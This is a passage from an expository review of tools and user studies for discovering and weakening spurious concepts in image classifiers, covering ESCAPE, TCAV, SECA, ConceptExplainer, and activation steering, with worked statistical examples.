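Kim and colleagues compute the score over all the pictures of a class, for example to see how many zebra pictures are sensitive to stripes. ESCAPE uses the score to see how concepts influence a model's errors. If the derivative is positive for 34 of the 40 cats on grass that the model calls dogs, the score for those cats is 0.85. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead.

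The two methods find the concept's direction differently. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random pictures, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The training produces a direction even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. They therefore repeat it, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected by chance.

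Ahn and colleagues use the average of the patches to avoid training so many classifiers. They describe no equivalent of the significance test, but a cautious user could define a concept from ten random patches and check that its attribution is clearly lower than that of grass.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, give some support for using an average. Their method takes the mean of the concept pictures and subtracts the mean of the concept and random pictures combined. They prove that this gives the same direction as a trained classifier under strong assumptions, including that both sets of points are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. In practice, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. For ResNet50, the type of network used in ESCAPE, computing the direction took 1.1 seconds with the average and 135 seconds with the classifier.

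ESCAPE computes a similar vector, but it measures the patches against the average of the task's own images and divides by the standard deviation. The division makes it more reasonable to assume that the activations have equal spread, but it doesn't account for correlations between them.

The larger difference is the number of examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept, while a click in ESCAPE selects ten. When they changed the random pictures, directions based on averages stayed more similar than directions from trained classifiers. For ResNet50, the mean similarities were 0.82 and 0.40, respectively. But they used the same concept pictures every time, so this test didn't measure how much the direction would change if another person chose different patches of grass.

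Counting only signs also makes the TCAV score unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that larger random samples make the concept's direction more consistent, but the score may still vary because of pictures whose derivative is zero. Averaging over several runs reduces the variation. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the instability to counting only signs. ESCAPE draws no random samples for its concept vector, but a derivative near zero could still change sign when the user adds or removes one patch.

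### Reading the Concept Association Plot

The *Concept Association Plot* shows both measures together. Its horizontal axis is the between-class disparity, with concepts that lean towards cats on the left and towards dogs on the right. Each concept has two circles, one above the other, with one for cats mistaken for dogs and one for dogs mistaken for cats. (Ahn and colleagues' description is inconsistent about which goes on top.) The further a circle is from the middle line, the more the concept influences that kind of error. A larger circle means more errors.

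One of the two experts who tried ESCAPE on the deliberately biased cat and dog data noticed that concepts leaning towards dogs, such as grass, tended to influence errors on cats, while concepts leaning towards cats, such as black at the far left of the plot, tended to influence errors on dogs. A model that has learned shortcuts from its training data should produce this pattern, because if it has learned to associate grass with dogs, it is more likely to mistake a cat on grass for a dog.

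Selecting a concept opens bar charts for each class and a list of the pictures that best match the concept. For grass, the charts matched the plot, and the other expert chose to weaken it by removing its direction from the training pictures' activations. Two other concepts were less clear.

The same expert had guessed that the model mistook people's skin for light fur. The best matches in the list for "person" were white and yellow cats, which he took as confirmation. However, these pictures also suggest that the "person" vector mostly represented a pale colour. And it's odd that pale cats matched best if skin makes the model answer "dog". A stronger test would use patches of clothing or darker skin and see whether the influence on errors remained.

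The researchers had biased the data to link cages with cats, and one expert correctly suspected this, but the plot showed that the "cage" concept had a similar influence on both kinds of error. The best matches for "cage" included tiles, walls, floor rugs and leashes, all with stripes or grids, and the leashes were noticeable in the dog pictures. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the model had learned these objects as one pattern. The patches may also have been too few or too similar to separate cages from other grids. In either case, a user who read only the label "cage" would have drawn the wrong conclusion about cages.

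Kim and colleagues used the same kind of list to check a concept vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the concept's examples included suits. A "CEO" score therefore partly measures clothing, though this is harmless in a demonstration.

A high attribution score can have the same problem. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive TCAV score may come from a different concept that is entangled with the one under test. It recommends checking that related concepts have the expected relationships and whether a vector depends on position, as a grass vector might if grass is usually at the bottom of the picture. It also recommends computing vectors in several layers, since layers can represent different aspects of the same concept, whereas ESCAPE's case studies use one late layer.

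Kim and colleagues' *relative* concept vectors are one way to separate related concepts. The classifier compares striped patches with dotted and meshed ones instead of random pictures, so the vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures. For the cage problem, a user could compare cages with leashes and tiles. ESCAPE's exclusive ranking has a similar purpose, but it changes only the association scores, not the concept vector.

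### Why the same stripes lean towards different classes

In the Pascal VOC demonstration, the user first compares birds with aeroplanes, using five concepts: grass, sky, cloud, straight lines, and red and blue stripes. All except grass are more strongly associated with aeroplanes. The best matches include aeroplanes with vapour trails for "cloud", runways for "straight", and aeroplanes with red and blue markings for the stripes. When the user replaces birds with trains, the stripes are more strongly associated with trains than with aeroplanes. Many of the trains have vivid markings and fill the picture.

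These findings are consistent. If the average score for stripes were 0.2 for birds, 0.5 for aeroplanes and 0.7 for trains, the aeroplane average would be 0.3 higher than that for birds and 0.2 lower than that for trains. The user still has to decide whether the link is a fault, because markings are part of an aeroplane, unlike the runway beneath it.

In a third comparison, the model mistook some bottles for chairs, and the concept "yellow" was strongly associated with chairs. The best matches for "yellow" were mostly wooden chairs or chairs on wooden floors, which shows that a colour concept can fit its name only loosely.

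Some errors depend on a combination of concepts. For example, some participants in ESCAPE's user study suspected pictures with black fur but no person. ESCAPE doesn't measure such combinations, and its exclusive ranking makes them harder to see because each picture counts towards only one concept. A user could select patches of black fur from pictures without people, but the patches wouldn't show that the person was missing.

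### Letting an algorithm or a crowd propose the concepts

ESCAPE's users have to think of a concept before the software can measure it. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an algorithm to propose concepts. SECA, the system presented in *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021), relies on paid crowd workers to name them.

| Tool | Who finds the concepts | Who names them | What a user can ask |
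|---|---|---|---|
| ESCAPE | The user | The user | Does this concept lean towards one of two classes and influence the errors? |
| ConceptExplainer | An algorithm | The user, as optional notes | Which concepts influence a class or a picture, and which do several classes share? |
| SECA | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | Which concepts, or combinations of them, go with a prediction? |

ConceptExplainer finds concepts with an algorithm called ACE. For each class, it takes 50 pictures, cuts them into segments at three levels of detail, and groups the segments by their activations. The software then computes TCAV scores and drops the groups whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. For 143 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this left 1,211 concepts. That is too many to inspect one by one, so the software clusters similar concepts from different classes, and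 the user browses the clusters.

One cluster contained stripes from both zebras and lionfish, which suggests that the network uses stripes to recognise both. The tool also shows the influence of each concept on individual pictures. In one demonstration, the network classified zebras as llamas when they were small in the picture and surrounded by grass and sky. In another, a tiger-stripe concept counted strongly against the class "tiger cat". The pictures showed that many of the "tiger cats" the network classified as tigers were mislabelled tigers.

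This approach can reveal a concept such as snow without anyone suspecting it first, but the algorithm also produces groups with no common theme. Ten people without deep learning expertise tried the tool and generally found it easy to use, though they sometimes got stuck on such groups. One asked why the letters "police" counted against "police van", which the tool offers no way to find out. It also can't measure whether snow and white fur together make "white wolf" more likely than either does alone, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

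SECA can handle combinations of concepts because it converts pictures into a table. The software first produces a heatmap for each picture. Workers draw boxes around the highlighted areas and type a word for each object and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue". The software merges spelling variants and synonyms, then builds a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept. A cell contains 1 if the concept appears in the picture's highlighted area and 0 if it doesn't. The user can combine columns with AND, OR and NOT, as in "black AND NOT person".

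Balayn and colleagues test each column with a chi-square test, which checks whether a concept and the model's prediction are independent. They measure the strength of the link with Cramér's V, which for two classes is

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of pictures. The result runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose the model labels 150 pictures "dog" and 150 "cat", and the heatmaps highlight grass in 120 of the first group and 30 of the second. Then χ² is 108 and V is 0.6. Unlike ESCAPE's disparity, this value does not grow just because one class has more pictures.

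One test of whether SECA finds known faults used models trained to tell women from men in photographs of pedestrians with added text. In the hardest version, women's pictures had either a white date or a yellow date and time, and men's had either a yellow date or a white date and time, so neither the colour nor the presence of a time was enough alone to separate them. SECA's strongest concepts were yellow hours and yellow minutes, both with V = 0.6. This is about as high as V could be, since it would be 0.58 if half of the women's pictures and none of the men's had a yellow time.

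Balayn and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to tell sharks, lobsters and tench (a freshwater fish) apart, expecting it to rely more on backgrounds. SECA found water at 0.70, grass at 0.58 and plates at 0.35. They write that such concepts weren't relevant before fine-tuning, but their results for the original model include water at about 0.6 and white plates at 0.31. The test therefore shows that SECA can find background concepts, but it is less convincing evidence that SECA can detect a change in their importance.

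SECA measures association in the parts of the picture that the heatmap highlights. This is closer to attribution than a count over whole pictures, but it doesn't test whether changing the concept would change the prediction. Heatmaps can also spill onto neighbouring objects. In one pedestrian experiment, "coat" was significantly linked to the prediction because coats were next to the added text. Its V was 0.19, and the researchers treat values below 0.2 as possible noise. With 300 pictures and two classes, a V of 0.11 passes their significance test, so the stricter cut-off removes many chance findings when a user searches through hundreds of combinations.

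The main drawback is the human work required. About 300 annotated pictures were enough to recover nearly all the concepts above 0.2 that the researchers found with 400, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. These figures come from tasks with two or three classes and from the researchers' own annotations. Crowd workers, who took an average of 28 minutes to annotate ten pictures, did less well on the fish task. At the finest level of detail, 48% of the concepts from their annotations matched the researchers', and they recovered 61% of the researchers' list.

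Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish", and some distinguished several kinds of shark fin, which the researchers had all called "fin". Merging words automatically also caused errors, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with network equipment.

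## How well people find spurious concepts with these tools

Ahn and colleagues tested how often ESCAPE's users think of the right concepts. They recruited 22 people through a university mailing list, all with experience in machine learning or statistics. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other eleven used a baseline system with only a confusion matrix and a list of images showing each image's true class, predicted class and confidence.

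### ESCAPE's controlled study

Both groups examined the classifier trained on the deliberately biased cat and dog data, in which the researchers had strengthened five links. Grass, people, and jeans or sky blue leaned towards dogs, while cages and red or pink objects leaned towards cats. Each session lasted an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. Participants thought aloud, and at first they had no predefined concepts to choose from. The counts show how many people in each group found each link:

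| Planted link | ESCAPE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| All five | 22 of 55 | 8 of 55 |

ESCAPE users found 40% of the links, and baseline users found 15%. Ahn and colleagues report no significance test for these results. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of about 0.03 for cages, 0.02 for grass and 0.67 for people. ESCAPE therefore probably helped with cages and grass, though neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five links. The difference for people could easily be due to chance.

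Ahn and colleagues also report a precision of 0.75 (the share of named concepts that were correct) and a recall of 0.39 (the share of correct concepts that people named) for human discovery. They don't say which group these figures describe, but the recall is close to the ESCAPE group's 40%. The precision is harder to interpret because participants in the two groups named 26 different concepts, including triangular ears and animals facing the front, and the researchers had an answer key for only five. Someone who named another concept might have found a real link that nobody had planted.

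On a five-point scale, ESCAPE users rated their system higher than baseline users rated theirs for usefulness (4.91 against 3.8, p = 0.001) and interactivity (4.33 against 3.7, p = 0.039), but slightly lower for ease of use (4.08 against 4.4, p = 0.081). The reported p-values are from one-tailed tests. The published means and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.08 for interactivity if each person contributed one score, so only the difference in usefulness is clear.

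The baseline reasonably represents what many engineers do, and Ahn and colleagues chose it because the tools from related studies were unavailable or needed extra data. But ESCAPE adds a scatter plot, a four-panel comparison, concept vectors and an association plot, so the study can't separate their effects. Participants said they relied mostly on the scatter plot and the four panels to form hypotheses. Much of ESCAPE's advantage in this task may therefore come from arranging the pictures well.

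Ahn and colleagues suggest that people missed the last two planted links because these were the weakest in the data, but they were also the least plausible. One participant reasoned aloud that cats live indoors and are likely to be in a cage. Common sense also connects dogs with grass, but not cats with pink objects. Participants could have found the cage and grass links by guessing from common sense alone, and the study can't show how often this happened.

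### Models with a hidden tag, stripe or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable result in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner. They wanted to know whether standard explanations of the model would reveal this reliance.

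Researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone age task, for example, every X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class might carry the tag.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a *spurious score*:

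$$SC=P\big(f(x+\text{signal})=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the class the model predicts for a picture without the signal, and *j* is the class linked to the signal. Suppose a model assigns 200 X-rays without the tag to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. This gave them models whose faults they knew for certain, which is rarely possible with natural data.

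The study tested three kinds of explanation. *Feature attribution* produces heatmaps, and the study used four gradient methods for this, not including Grad-CAM. For *concept activation*, it used TCAV. *Training point ranking* lists the training pictures that most influenced the model's answer on a given test picture.

For the heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

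| Comparison | Three of the methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged X-ray, with an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious model's map of a clean X-ray, with the normal model's map | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, with the ideal map showing only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlight the tag when it is in the picture and the model uses it. The same comparison gave only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background.

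The second row represents an engineer who has only clean X-rays. A high value means that the spurious model's maps look like the normal model's, as they did with Guided Backprop. The other three methods gave values that count as weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so their maps differed between the two models. This difference is little help to the engineer, who has no normal model for comparison and no tag in the X-rays to connect it with.

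In the third row, which concerns false alarms, the normal model ignores the tag, but its heatmaps still highlight it moderately. For dog breeds, this similarity was higher, at 0.73 to 0.81. An engineer who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. *Feature salience* (2026) offers a reason for such errors. Based on experiments with watermarks and lightness, it argues that explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

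TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they supplied it. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not distinguish the spurious model's scores from the normal model's. So a user who doesn't think to test the tag won't discover it from the scores of other concepts.

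Letting an algorithm propose the concepts doesn't reliably solve this problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, the method ConceptExplainer uses. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the test pictures and didn't work for stripes or blur. A concept that never becomes a separate segment can't appear in the list the user browses. ESCAPE also builds concepts from segments, so it would probably have the same difficulty with blur.

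Training point ranking revealed the signal when the test picture contained it, because training pictures with the same signal then ranked highest. But the ranking could also make a faulty model look better. A common check is the share of the most influential pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture, and this share increased when the model relied on the signal.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

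Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group which spurious signals might be present and told the other group nothing. Participants saw heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

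| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the spurious signals and used TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

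The table supports a slightly milder conclusion. Among people who had not been told about the spurious concept, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With heatmaps and TCAV, people also rated the spurious model a point below the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and many engineers would still release a model with a neutral rating.

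Whether people would recommend a model is also a poor measure of whether they have noticed a fault in it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Ahn and colleagues used a more direct test, asking participants to name the link. In its study of cat and dog models, *Explaning with trees* (2024) counted a bias as detected if a volunteer noticed that the model focused on the background, but as identified only if the volunteer named the cushion, grid or person.

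### Whether the user sees the signal at all

Some of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which pictures people inspect. A heatmap can highlight only what is in the picture, so a map of a dog on a sofa can't show that the model relies on grass. To find that out, the user needs a picture with grass and a heatmap for the "dog" score, since a map for another class may leave the grass out. Training point ranking also requires a test picture with grass, and TCAV works only if someone proposes grass as a concept.

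ESCAPE makes the first of these conditions much easier to meet. It shows the user cats that the model confidently called dogs, and many of those are on grass, so the user sees the grass without having to suspect it beforehand. This works because the correlation in the cat and dog data is incomplete, so the test set contains cats on grass that the model gets wrong.

In the bone age task, the tag marked only the "pre-puberty" class. If the test X-rays followed the same pattern, the tag would cause no errors, and users would see no reason in ESCAPE's confusion matrix to look at tagged X-rays. AttributionScanner also groups correct predictions, so it might still show that the model used the corner of the picture. Nobody has run ESCAPE's study on a model with a perfectly correlated signal, so its results don't contradict those of Adebayo and colleagues for that case.

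Sixt and colleagues provide more evidence that the choice and arrangement of pictures matter. They built a dataset of two abstract animals, made of blocks, whose legs point inwards or outwards. They made colour and block shape partly predictive too, and trained a model that relied on colour and, less strongly, on shape. In the main experiment, 240 people judged which attributes the model used. Some saw a plain grid of 50 pictures in five columns, which ran from pictures the model very confidently assigned to one class to those it very confidently assigned to the other. Others saw either automatically discovered concepts or *counterfactuals*, which are pictures altered to change the model's answer.

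People with the plain grid did better than those with the concepts and about as well as those with counterfactuals, though counterfactuals helped with some attributes. The concepts in this experiment were only weakly related to the model's score, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34, and users could not define their own, so the result doesn't show that ESCAPE's concepts are useless. It suggests that comparing ESCAPE with a grid that arranges the same pictures by the model's score would be a harder test than comparing it with an image list.

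People miss many faults even when the display is well arranged. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier experiment with 30 people and a similar display, 83% recognised that the model used the position of the limbs, but only 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a bias in the animals' rotation. Most correctly rejected features that the model didn't use, so they weren't just naming every feature.

Heatmaps can also help when users are looking at the relevant pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied five pictures with a model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, heatmaps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and another method improved these predictions. People predicted less accurately with uninformative heatmaps than with none.

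### Whether the signal is easy to see

Background blur may be harder to notice than grass, cages or hospital tags because it isn't a distinct object, and a person may take it for ordinary photography. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps and TCAV did not reliably reveal blur even when the researchers tested for it directly. Training point ranking did bring more blurred training pictures to the top when the test picture was blurred, but a user would still have to notice the blur.

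People also agree more about obvious patterns. In the user study of *ASAP*, a tool for examining detectors of AI-generated images, participants consistently noticed that pictures of horses with riders formed a pattern, but the finer patterns they reported varied from person to person. Adding a second or third inspector may therefore help more with subtle faults than with obvious ones, provided at least one of them can see the signal.

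People may be unable to identify some spurious cues, however a tool arranges the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that networks exploit subtle cues in medical images that people don't notice, including cues related to patients' sensitive attributes. An inspector might still notice that the model does worse for one hospital or group of patients, if someone has recorded that information.

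### Whether the user expects it

Participants in ESCAPE's study knew they were looking for links between concepts and classes, but not which ones. Some studies tell participants more. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks users to correct models that base their answers on named or illustrated concepts. Its instructions explain shortcut learning with an example of wolves and snow, and ask users to mark concepts that focus on the wrong thing. This is a reasonable way to collect corrections, but it doesn't measure whether people would have suspected a problem on their own.

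Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested this more directly. They trained a fair face-recognition model and two biased ones. One biased model's training data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other's did the same for dark-skinned faces. Forty participants each completed 32 trials comparing heatmaps from a fair and a biased model. When the dark-skinned faces had all been shown from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the light-skinned faces had all been shown from the front, participants chose the biased model 58.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance. Their confidence did not reliably indicate which model was fair.

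This bias is harder to see than a spurious concept such as grass, because it comes from which poses the training data contained for each group, and a heatmap of one face cannot show that. The participants also had no tool for finding errors. The result is therefore evidence against using heatmaps alone, but only weak evidence about systems like ESCAPE.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, used example pictures instead of heatmaps. They asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If the AI relied on a feature, all five shared it with the original picture; otherwise, only two or three did. So if the AI relied on the background, all five pictures had the same background as the original, and a careful user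 should rate the AI lower.

| Feature | Rating when all five pictures shared it | Rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher for keeping the three relevant features but didn't rate it lower for keeping the background, although an instruction video had warned them that overly similar pictures might mean the AI would fail elsewhere. Only 5 of the 59 people rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher than identical ones, while 14 preferred identical backgrounds and 40 showed no clear preference. When the pictures varied in distance, the most important feature, people preferred the background to stay the same.

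The participants rated how well the AI had done its job and were not asked whether it used the background. Some may have noticed the repetition and thought it harmless. But users of concept tools face a similar task. When they look through the best matches for a concept, they have to notice what the pictures share besides that concept and treat it as a possible fault.

*Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) warns of confirmation bias when people compare a heatmap with the area they expect to see highlighted. A user who believes the model relies on grass may take a highlighted lawn as proof, but the false alarms reported by Adebayo and colleagues show that a heatmap can highlight a feature the model ignores. The same bias can hide a real fault if a user who trusts the model sees the dog highlighted and doesn't check whether the model used its shape or its collar.

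Common sense can strengthen this bias. Ahn and colleagues suggest using it to filter out implausible concepts and save time, but the filter could also remove the pink objects that almost no one found. Spurious correlations often come from accidents of data collection, so they can involve concepts that seem implausible.

### Trying to refute a hypothesis

A user can limit confirmation bias by writing down a falsifiable hypothesis before looking for more evidence. For example, "The model mistakes cats for dogs more often on grass than indoors" predicts a difference that the user can count, whereas "The model has a problem with grass" is too vague to test. This matters even with a good slice discovery algorithm, since about a quarter of the students' hypotheses in the study by Johnson and colleagues were false.

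The user should then look for pictures that would refute the hypothesis, starting with a random sample of cats on grass that includes the model's correct answers. If the model misclassifies 40% of them, as in the running example, it has only about a 0.6% chance of getting ten random ones right, so ten correct answers would be strong evidence against an effect of that size. Pictures of cats on green carpets and dogs on bare floors can help separate the effect of grass from the effects of its colour and other outdoor features. For a tag or watermark, the user can replicate the spurious score by pasting the mark onto clean pictures and counting how often the answer changes.

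*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) recommends a similar cycle for medical models, in which researchers explain what the model does, test the explanation rigorously and revise it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) similarly instructs its software agent to keep a list of hypotheses, update the list as it sees new images and scores, and report a bias only after several experiments support it.

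Finding no spurious link is only limited evidence that a model has none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a link as strong as the one between grass and dogs, and that users never report a link that isn't there. ESCAPE users found the grass link 64% of the time, so if one user finds nothing, the chance that such a link exists falls to 27%. For a link as faint as the one between pink objects and cats, which only one in eleven users found, the chance falls to 48%. If three users search independently and all find nothing, the chances fall to 5% and 43%. Searches by people who share the same common sense are not fully independent, so the real reductions would probably be smaller.

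## Weakening a concept's influence through the model or the data

A user who still believes, after testing, that the classifier links grass with dogs can try to weaken that link. Some tools edit the activations inside the network, some change how much weight a concept carries in the decision, and others change the training images. Editing the activations can take effect at once, but it may alter only a single prediction. Changing the training images takes longer because it requires retraining the classifier.

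### Removing a concept from the activations

In ESCAPE, the user selects a concept and decides how many training pictures to correct. The software takes the pictures at the top of the concept's combined ranking and removes the concept's direction from their activations:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}{\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_c}\,\mathbf{v}_c$$

Here **v** holds the activations of one picture and **v**_c is the concept vector. The fraction measures how far **v** extends in the concept's direction, and the subtraction removes that part. For example, if a layer has two activations per picture, a picture of a dog on a lawn might have activations (3, 4) and the grass concept vector might be (1, 0). The fraction is then 3, so the software subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The picture's similarity to grass is now zero, and its second activation is unchanged. Ahn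 and colleagues borrowed this projection from research on language, where it removes gender bias from the vectors that represent words.

The projection removes everything in the concept's direction, whether or not it came from grass. Suppose the network represents a dog's muzzle by the direction (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with grass. A picture of a dog indoors with a clear muzzle, five units along that direction, is also at (3, 4). The projection moves this picture to (0, 4) too, which cuts its muzzle signal from 5 to 3.2. A concept vector that mixes several things, like the "cage" vector that also matched tiles and leashes, is likely to remove more of the signal from other features.

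ESCAPE limits the damage by editing only some of the pictures. Its *Debias View* plots the remaining bias against the number of edited pictures, and the user sets the trade-off with a slider. The expert who had decided to weaken grass could edit up to 413 pictures and chose 200, where the curve began to flatten. In the user study, 8 of the 11 ESCAPE users also chose the point where the curve flattens, 2 chose the number that removed the most bias, and 1 edited as many pictures as possible. Three participants found this view less useful than the other views or weren't sure that the model needed correcting.

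The printed formula for the remaining bias appears to contain a mistake. With *D* for the between-class disparity, it is

$$1-\frac{D_{after}-D_{before}}{D_{before}}$$

If the disparity falls from 200 to 100, the formula gives 1.5, and if it falls to zero, the formula gives 2. The "remaining bias" therefore rises as the bias falls. The chart starts at 1 and goes down, so Ahn and colleagues presumably divide the disparity after the edit by the disparity before it, which gives 0.5 and 0 in these cases.

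Even with the right formula, the curve describes only the edited activations. The software computes the disparity from the same similarities that the projection has set to zero, so the curve could fall while the classifier still uses grass as before.

Changing the classifier requires training it on the edited activations, and Ahn and colleagues don't say how they did this. The edited activations come from a late layer of the network, so one option is to keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain the later ones. New pictures would still produce grass activations, so the correction would work only if the later layers had learned to give grass less weight. Another option is to also apply the projection to the activations of every new picture. This would completely block the grass direction in this layer, along with the part of the muzzle signal that overlaps with it.

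The reported gains in accuracy are small. The last column is a control, in which the researchers edited randomly chosen pictures from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Concept | Pictures edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, biased | Grass | 200 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.915 |
| Cats and dogs, biased | People | 100 | 0.918 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
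| Cats and dogs, original | Grass | 400 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| Cats and dogs, original | Cages | 200 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| CelebA, gender | Smiling | 300 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| CelebA, gender | Eyeglasses | 600 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Trains and aeroplanes | Straight lines | 50 | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.811 |

The largest gain was 1.4 percentage points, for grass in the deliberately biased data, and the others were between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Accuracy rose in all seven cases and fell in all four controls, so the choice of pictures probably matters. But the researchers give one figure per setting with no measure of variation between training runs, and the control did not always use the same number of pictures as the correction.

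Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether the edit worked. Before the edit, the model trained on the biased data scored 0.918, higher than the 0.880 of the model trained on the original data, so either the planted bias did little harm to this score or the two models were tested on different images. Accuracy on images of cats on grass would have measured the edit's effect more directly.

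### Steering the activations of one picture

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studied *activation steering*, a faster kind of edit that requires no retraining. The user changes an activation while the model is processing a picture and sees whether the answer changes. The model was CLIP, which classifies a picture by choosing the text description that fits it best.

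In this workflow, the user doesn't have to build concepts from image patches. A *sparse autoencoder*, which is a second network trained on the model's activations, breaks them down into components that ideally have one meaning each:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here **v**_j is the direction of component *j* and *a_j* is how active it is in this picture. The vector **b** is a constant, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A web tool called SemanticLens shows a text label and example pictures for each component. It ranks the components by attribution, which it calculates as the activation times the gradient of the score:

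$$R_j=a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If the score *y* rose in a straight line with the activation, *R_j* would be exactly the amount lost by switching the component off. The user can check by moving a slider *m* between −1 and 1, which changes the activation to

$$a_j'=a_j(1+m)$$

A value of −1 switches the component off, and a value of 1 doubles its activation. In one demonstration, a skin lesion model misclassified a melanoma because the word "regular" was overlaid on the image. Switching off a component that responds to text restored the correct answer.

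In principle, this approach can avoid the overlap problem in ESCAPE's projection. An autoencoder with separate components for grass and muzzle could describe the indoor dog at (3, 4) as five units of muzzle and no grass, so switching off grass would leave that description unchanged. This works only if the autoencoder has found both components and steering them has an effect. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10–15% of such components in CLIP could be steered meaningfully.

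Eight machine learning researchers and engineers tried the tool in sessions of about 40 minutes. Only one had used activation steering before. In the first task, text on a picture overrode what the picture showed, so that a banana could be classified as a zebra. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved CLIP's prediction of the person's job towards lower-status professions. Each task had two pictures, and the tool displayed the true label beside them. Participants first studied the attributions alone and then received the steering controls.

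| Outcome | Text on the picture | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

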